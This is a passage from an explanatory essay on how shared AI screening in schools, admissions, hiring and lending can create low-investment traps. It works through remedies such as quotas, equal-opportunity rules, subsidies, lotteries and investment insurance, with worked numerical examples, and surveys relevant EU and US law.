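Early-warning systems can help when schools act on them. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites a 2017 experiment by Ann-Marie Faria and colleagues in which such a system reduced chronic absence and failed courses. A pessimistic prediction can prove false because it prompts the school to help the pupil. Retraining a model on the results can then cause the opposite error from a trap. Suppose help cuts dropout among red-listed pupils from 30% to 15%. A model retrained on those records may underestimate their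 risk without help and mark the next such pupils green, so the help stops and 30% drop out again.

Perdomo and colleagues doubt that Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. Perdomo told The Markup that the state's schools are so segregated that data on whole schools or districts would predict dropout equally well. A state could then send money to schools with high dropout rates without labelling individual pupils. If dropout depends so heavily on which school a child attends, it is less surprising that giving each pupil a colour-coded risk label made little difference.

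### AI in admissions

Admissions scores are closer to the theory than dropout scores, because they are used to decide who gets in rather than who gets extra attention. From 2013 until 2020, for example, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model to score applicants to its doctoral programme. The model learned from the admissions committee's past decisions, as Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen describe in *GRADE* (2014). It therefore predicted whom the committee would choose, not who would do well, and could repeat a low opinion of some applicants without ever testing it.

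Newer systems often share the decision with people. Virginia Tech began using AI to score application essays alongside a human reader in its 2025–26 admissions cycle, with a second person brought in when the two scores were too far apart. This limits the model's influence on any one applicant's result. But if many universities bought the same essay scorer, students could start writing for it, and their higher scores might reflect gaming rather than investment.

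Neither case provides evidence on whether students study more, study less or apply elsewhere because of the AI. Students are less likely to hear about how an essay model scores than about the return of affirmative action in Texas.

### When a score travels

Corbae and Glover's two-gatekeeper problem could in principle arise with any AI score that employers, lenders and schools all use. Suppose an employer and a lender each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, 1% of good applicants are denied both the job and the loan. If both use the same score and make the same errors, 10% are denied both, and not having the job makes it harder to build the record they need to get a loan later.

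Sharing a score in this way also links different investments. Students who know that a lender will one day look at their school results have an extra reason to study, but those whose results are already poor may find studying, training and repaying all less rewarding. Evidence from credit checks supports part of the first effect, since people with good scores repaid less carefully when employers stopped checking their credit. It supports the second much less, because clearing an old bankruptcy barely affected Americans' work.

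Most of what researchers know about scores used in more than one area of life comes from credit reports, which landlords and insurers use as well as lenders. Wisconsin's risk scores went to schools, and pymetrics reused its game results among employers, but the studies of those systems did not track whether the scores were also used in lending or other decisions about the same people. Dobbie and colleagues could measure effects across areas only because they could link bankruptcy filings to tax records. An equivalent study of AI scores would need vendors or courts to release data on identifiable people.

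## Remedies and what supports them

A remedy can end a low-investment trap only if it raises the return to investment or lowers its cost for long enough that people respond. Many proposals for fairer screening aim instead to equalize acceptance rates or reduce the number of people rejected everywhere, which can raise the return to investment, lower it or leave it unchanged. Most of the evidence on these effects is theoretical. Experiments and field studies have tested quotas and subsidies, but nobody appears to have tested a remedy on a trap created by shared software.

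### Equal acceptance rates

The most direct remedy would be to make employers treat people with the same test result alike. Coate and Loury point out that both groups would then face the same return on investing and invest at the same rate. They set this aside because a regulator would have to see everything the employer sees, including how the interview went. Instead they study a quota that requires employers to accept the same share of each group, which a regulator can check by counting.

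Suppose that, in the worked example, group A is in the good outcome and group B is in the trap. Employers accept 84% of group A (the 80% who are qualified and a fifth of the rest) and 16% of group B. A new law requires equal acceptance rates, and employers comply by raising group B's rate to 84%.

The quota could work perfectly, to the point that the government could repeal it without changing anything. If 80% of group B's members qualify and employers are lenient toward the group, employers will accept 84% of its members even without a quota.

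But only 40% of group B is qualified on the day the law takes effect. If employers accept everyone in the group who passes or gets an unclear result, they accept 52% of the group. Another 48% fail, and employers must accept two thirds of them to reach 84%. A qualified member of group B is now certain of a job, but an unqualified one has a 73% chance, so the return falls from 40 to 27 and only 27% of the next cohort qualifies. Employers then have to accept even more people who failed, and the return falls further until it settles at 20, with employers accepting three quarters of those who fail.

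| Per 100 applicants from group B | Good outcome | Patronising outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people, all accepted | 80 | 20 |
| Unqualified people accepted with unclear results | 4 | 16 |
| Unqualified people accepted after failing | 0 | 48 |
| Total accepted | 84 | 84 |
| Return to investment | 80 | 20 |
| Employer's gain or loss | +60 | −300 |

Both outcomes satisfy the quota because employers reject 16% of the group in each. In one, 20% of people are unqualified and each of them has an 80% chance of rejection. In the other, 80% are unqualified and each of them has a 20% chance.

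Employers will put up with the losses only if group B is small. They could also equalise the rates by rejecting people from group A with unclear results, which costs them 0.54 per person on average because 12 out of 13 of those people are qualified. Accepting someone from group B who failed costs 5. If b is group B's share of all applicants, employers prefer to accept failing members of group B when

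5 × b < 0.54 × (1 − b),

which means when b is below about 9.7%. For a minority that small, Coate and Loury prove that the patronising outcome is the only stable one. If employers thought that 79% of group B was qualified instead of 80%, they would accept a few people who failed, and six cohorts later only 21% would qualify. Ending the quota at that point would put group B back in the original trap.

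Coate and Loury also show that a quota is sure to remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has invested, or if the average person would find training a poor investment even with the strongest possible incentive. In the example, a quota is safe if fewer than half of a group would qualify under the lenient rule.

Evidence from people's behaviour favours quotas more than the theory does. Workers in the laboratory test of this model did not settle into the patronising outcome. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, attribute this to a "certainty effect" that raised investment. That makes sense if people place extra value on certainty, because a qualified worker in the patronising outcome is certain to get the job. India's job quota raised schooling, but it kept the educational requirements, so employers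 could not fill it with people who lacked them. A quota with a minimum standard therefore has better support than one without.

### Equal acceptance of qualified people

Zhu argues that algorithms make a better rule possible. A regulator can't inspect an employer's hunch, but it can require a firm to keep its model's prediction for every applicant, and it can write rules that refer to those predictions. Zhu studies a rule called equal opportunity, which requires a firm to accept the same share of *qualified* people from each group. Zhu proves that this rule ends statistical discrimination in Coate and Loury's model. Every lasting outcome under the rule treats the groups alike and would continue if the regulator withdrew the rule.

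To see why, suppose a firm must accept a certain share of a group's qualified members. It profits most by accepting the applicants most likely to be qualified, down to some cutoff score. Both groups take the same test, so a given cutoff lets in the same share of qualified people from each. Equal shares therefore require equal cutoffs. Equal cutoffs also let in the same share of unqualified people, so the return to investment is the same in both groups and they invest equally. The firm then has no reason to treat them differently, even without the rule.

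Accepting people who failed helped employers meet the quota but doesn't help them meet this rule, because everyone who fails in the example is unqualified. The employer must either be lenient with both groups, which at first loses 36 per 100 applicants from group B, or be strict with both, which gives up 28 per 100 applicants from group A. It chooses leniency if group B makes up less than about 44% of applicants, and group B then leaves the trap. If group B is larger, the employer becomes strict with everyone, and group A falls into the trap too.

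Zhu's theorem is consistent with that result because it guarantees equal treatment but not high investment. If both groups start in the low-investment trap, they are already equal and the rule changes nothing. This limitation matters because shared screening could trap a whole population.

Zhu also proves that no rule can reliably do this if the firm's data omit group membership. Suppose applicants have grades and a reference letter that describes them as "wonderful" or "bad". In one market, the words describe real qualities. In another, prejudiced referees use them as code for the applicant's group. Without a record of group membership, the two markets can produce identical data, so a regulator can't allow the fair practice while forbidding the unfair one.

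The main practical difficulty is selective labels, because the regulator has to know how many qualified people the firm turned away. In the trap, 40 of every 100 people in group B are qualified, but the employer hires only 16 of them. If it counts everyone it rejected as unqualified, which is common in hiring software, its records show 16 qualified people and 16 hires. An auditor would then find that the employer hired 100% of qualified people in both groups, when the true rates are 100% for group A and 40% for group B.

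In *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, Zhu (2024) proves that equal opportunity can fail when a firm's predictions are biased, and proposes an alternative called "mistaken identity". The firm works out what its model would predict for an applicant as a member of each group, averages the predictions and applies one cutoff to the average. In Zhu's example, an applicant with an unclear result has a 92% chance of being qualified in group A and 67% in group B, so all such applicants are scored at about 79%. If the firm wrongly believes that nobody in group B with an unclear result is qualified, the average drops to 46%, but it is still the same for both groups, so the firm has to treat these applicants alike.

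A firm with that belief might still become strict with everyone, because it would expect leniency to lose money unless group B made up less than about 13% of applicants. Zhu's proof also assumes that the bias disappears once the groups are equally qualified. It may not disappear if it comes from selective labels, since a firm that is strict with everyone has no outcome data for applicants with unclear results. Both of Zhu's rules have only theoretical support so far.

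### Temporary rules

A temporary rule is enough if the outcome it produces can sustain itself. Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, model workers who choose how much education to get, enter a temporary job market and later move to a permanent one. Their proposed rule requires firms to hire equal shares of both groups into temporary jobs. For permanent jobs, firms can hire whomever they like, using each worker's record of good and bad results.

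When more members of a group do well at work, investment becomes easier for the group's next generation. Early gains therefore lead to further gains, until firms would hire the groups equally without the rule. Hu and Chen show that in some market conditions this outcome is better for everyone than the outcome under open discrimination or under hiring that ignores group membership.

This design also reduces the risk of a patronising outcome, because the larger reward comes later and depends on performance. Suppose 40 of the job's value of 100 comes from being hired and 60 from being kept on, and employers keep only qualified people. At the acceptance rates in the patronising outcome, an unqualified person would expect 32 and a qualified person 100, so the return on becoming qualified would be 68 instead of 20. But this works only if the first job reveals who is qualified, and Hu and Chen assume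 that the two groups have the same underlying ability.

Komiyama and Noda also favour temporary measures, but for a different problem. In their model, firms underestimate a minority because they have hired too few of its members. They study hiring subsidies and the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to consider minority candidates at the interview stage, and conclude that these should end once firms have enough data. In a low-investment trap, a measure has to last until a new cohort has trained under it, which could take years even if firms have plenty of data.

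### When workers also distrust employers

All of these remedies assume that people will respond once employers change. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) questions this with a model in which employers invest too, for example in flexible hours or a welcoming workplace. Workers can't be sure which employers have invested, just as employers can't be sure which workers are qualified. If workers expect bad treatment, they don't train or apply, so employers have no reason to improve the workplace.

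A rule that employers must make offers to equal shares of each group's applicants can't end this, because an employer with no applicants from a group has nobody to make an offer to. The rule can even make things worse. Suppose a few employers have invested in attracting minority workers and hire the few they think are qualified. If the rule forces them to hire many more, and these extra workers lose them money on average, they have less reason to attract minority applicants. Craig and Fryer prove that if both sides start pessimistic enough, employers stop investing, workers stop applying and investment falls to zero.

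A quota based on actual hires prevents employers from using a lack of applicants as an excuse. But if nobody from the minority applies, an employer can comply only by hiring nobody. Small groups also face a lasting disadvantage in the model, because adapting a workplace for a group costs an employer the same fixed amount whatever the group's size.

Craig and Fryer propose "investment insurance". The government sees a rough version of the employer's information and promises to hire rejected applicants it believes are qualified. A matching guarantee covers employers that invest. In their model, no other policy does better.

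In the worked example, only workers need the guarantee. Suppose the government promises an equally good job to anyone with an unclear result whom employers reject. If people believe the promise, the return is 80 and 80% qualify. Employers that realise this will hire people with unclear results, so the government may never have to hire anyone. If people don't believe the promise, only 40% qualify, and the government must hire 36 people per 100 applicants, a third of them unqualified. The cost of the guarantee therefore depends mostly on whether people trust it.

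Craig and Fryer's evidence comes from two American programmes, Year Up and Per Scholas, which train disadvantaged young people and match them with employers who want their skills. In randomised trials, participants earned about 30% more than the comparison group, whereas the average gain across 207 other training programmes was 9.3%. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary. They chose these two programmes for their unusual success, and the programmes may have worked because the training was good, whether or not trainees or employers had been pessimistic beforehand.

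### Paying people to invest

Coate and Loury generally prefer subsidies for workers to subsidies for employers, because a bonus for workers who get the better job raises the return to investment under any given rule. In the worked example, a bonus of just over 56 for members of group B raises their return under the strict rule to more than 62.5. More than 62.5% of them then qualify, so employers do better by being lenient. Once employers have switched, the bonus can end, because the lenient rule leads 80% to qualify without it.

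Paying for part of the training has the same effect. If a subsidy cuts everyone's cost by just over 22.5, enough people qualify even under the strict rule. Either policy costs about 14 per worker for one cohort. The average worker in every later cohort is better off by 44, counting both the improved chance of a job and the cost of training. These figures depend on the example's cost distribution, but they show why a temporary subsidy could be good value if a trap exists. If there is no trap, investment falls back when the subsidy ends.

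A subsidy to employers can also work but is easier to get wrong. A payment of between 1 and 5 for each hire from group B makes it profitable to accept applicants with unclear results but not those who fail. Above 5, employers gain by accepting everyone in the group, so its members have no reason to train. Coate and Loury show that a large employer subsidy can worsen the stereotype. In Dianat and colleagues' laboratory experiment, hiring subsidies nearly eliminated discrimination, but most of the gap returned when the subsidies ended.

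Coate and Loury mention that a bonus fails if employers accept nobody from a group, because nobody can earn it. A training subsidy would still help, but they leave it out of the comparison because a regulator can't see how hard someone studies. This objection is weaker where the investment is visible, as with tuition fees. Liu and colleagues find that subsidising investment raises the disadvantaged group's qualified share even when no accurate classifier exists. They distinguish this from paying for exam preparation that improves scores without improving ability, which could hurt disadvantaged groups.

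A subsidy also works only if the gatekeeper notices the change. In the example, a strict employer would see the share of applicants who pass rise from 16% to 25%, and would have to infer that applicants with unclear results had also become more likely to be qualified.

### Remedies aimed at sharing

Other proposals are meant to make screening less uniform, for instance by having several independent systems screen each applicant. The table extends the earlier five-application example to other numbers of systems, with each system screening one application.

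| Independent systems | Return if employers are strict | Return if employers are lenient | Share who qualify in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 40% or 80% |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 64% |
| 3 | 78 | 51 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 92 | 33 | 62.5% |

Here a second independent system is enough to end the low-investment trap, but it also lowers investment in a population that was already doing well. A third does not raise investment in the long run. Buying from a second vendor may not provide a second independent system, because the larger language models make such similar mistakes.

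A lottery is another way to make employers' decisions differ. Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that institutions should use randomness when machine learning helps them allocate scarce resources. The effect on investment depends on who is in the lottery. Suppose everyone is in the trap, all employers share one test and each person applies to five employers. If each employer accepts a random 15% of people with unclear results, the return rises from 40 to about 62, almost enough to make leniency worthwhile. If each accepts a random 15% of everyone it would have rejected, the return falls to about 18, because this lottery mostly helps unqualified people. In the good outcome, even a lottery limited to people with unclear results lowers the return if employers use it to reject some they would otherwise have accepted.

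The opposite approach is to have one large gatekeeper commit publicly to a lenient rule. In the single-application example, a monopolist could do this profitably. A contract with employers or a regulator could make the promise believable and hold the gatekeeper to it while it takes early losses.

These remedies interfere with one another. Splitting one gatekeeper into five equal ones would prevent a single mistaken belief from dominating the market, but none of the five could profitably end an existing trap alone. A lottery makes it harder for people to know what an announced rule will reward. Publishing the rule also helps people game it. In the example, leniency is no longer profitable once about 11% of the unqualified people who would have failed learn how to get an unclear result.

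The right remedy depends on where a population starts and on whether leniency would lead more people to train. The support for this is theoretical. In practice, breaking up a shared system could also discard useful information, as bans on employers' credit checks seem to have done for Black job-seekers.

### What the law requires

Current law deals mainly with discrimination and disclosure. The EU's AI Act classes systems for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring as high-risk. Their makers will have to examine training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. According to the *National Law Review*, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The earlier date applies to hiring, admissions and credit scoring.

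One of the postponed duties comes close to addressing self-fulfilling beliefs. It requires makers of systems that keep learning in use to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. This would cover a model whose errors feed back into its training data. It is less clear whether the duty covers a low-investment trap, because the predictions in a trap are accurate.

Some remedies could raise legal problems. Many methods for making algorithms fairer use group membership, which appears to conflict with equal treatment under EU law unless it counts as justified "positive action". *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that this framing wrongly assumes the algorithm was neutral to begin with, and that some of these methods are better seen as ways to avoid discriminating. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 against university admissions programmes that take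 race into account. Zhu suggests that mistaken identity might be lawful where equal opportunity is not, because it treats applicants with the same features alike whatever their race. But the calculation still uses race, and Zhu says it is unclear how the court would view that.

US federal law has no general audit requirement for AI hiring tools. The Civil Rights Act lets applicants challenge a screening practice that excludes one group much more often than another without a good business reason, although a 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. Lenders must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which can at least show them what to improve.

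Some states and cities go further. An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 bars employers from using AI in employment decisions when it has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in those decisions. California's October 2025 rules apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses certain automated tools. The employer must publish a summary that compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex and by race and ethnicity.

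An audit of this kind would catch some of the bad outcomes in the worked example and miss others.

| Groups A and B | Acceptance rates | Share of qualified people accepted | Returns to investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only group B in the trap | 84% and 16% | 100% and 40% | 80 and 40 |
| Patronising quota | 84% and 84% | 100% and 100% | 80 and 20 |
| Both groups in the trap | 16% and 16% | 40% and 40% | 40 and 40 |

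Comparing acceptance rates reveals only the first of these outcomes. Comparing how often qualified people get in does no better, even with perfect data. To find the patronising quota, an auditor would also have to measure how often unqualified people get in, because the return on training depends on the difference between the two rates. To find a trap that holds both groups, the auditor would have to measure the level of the return as well as the gap between groups, and find out whether more people would train if the return rose.

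None of these laws requires an auditor to measure the return to investment, although practical methods exist. An auditor could estimate the reward for appearing qualified by submitting pairs of applications that differ in only one qualification and recording how much it improves the chance of acceptance, much as Wang and colleagues did with language models. Measuring the reward for being qualified would require employers to accept a random sample of borderline applicants and track how they do.
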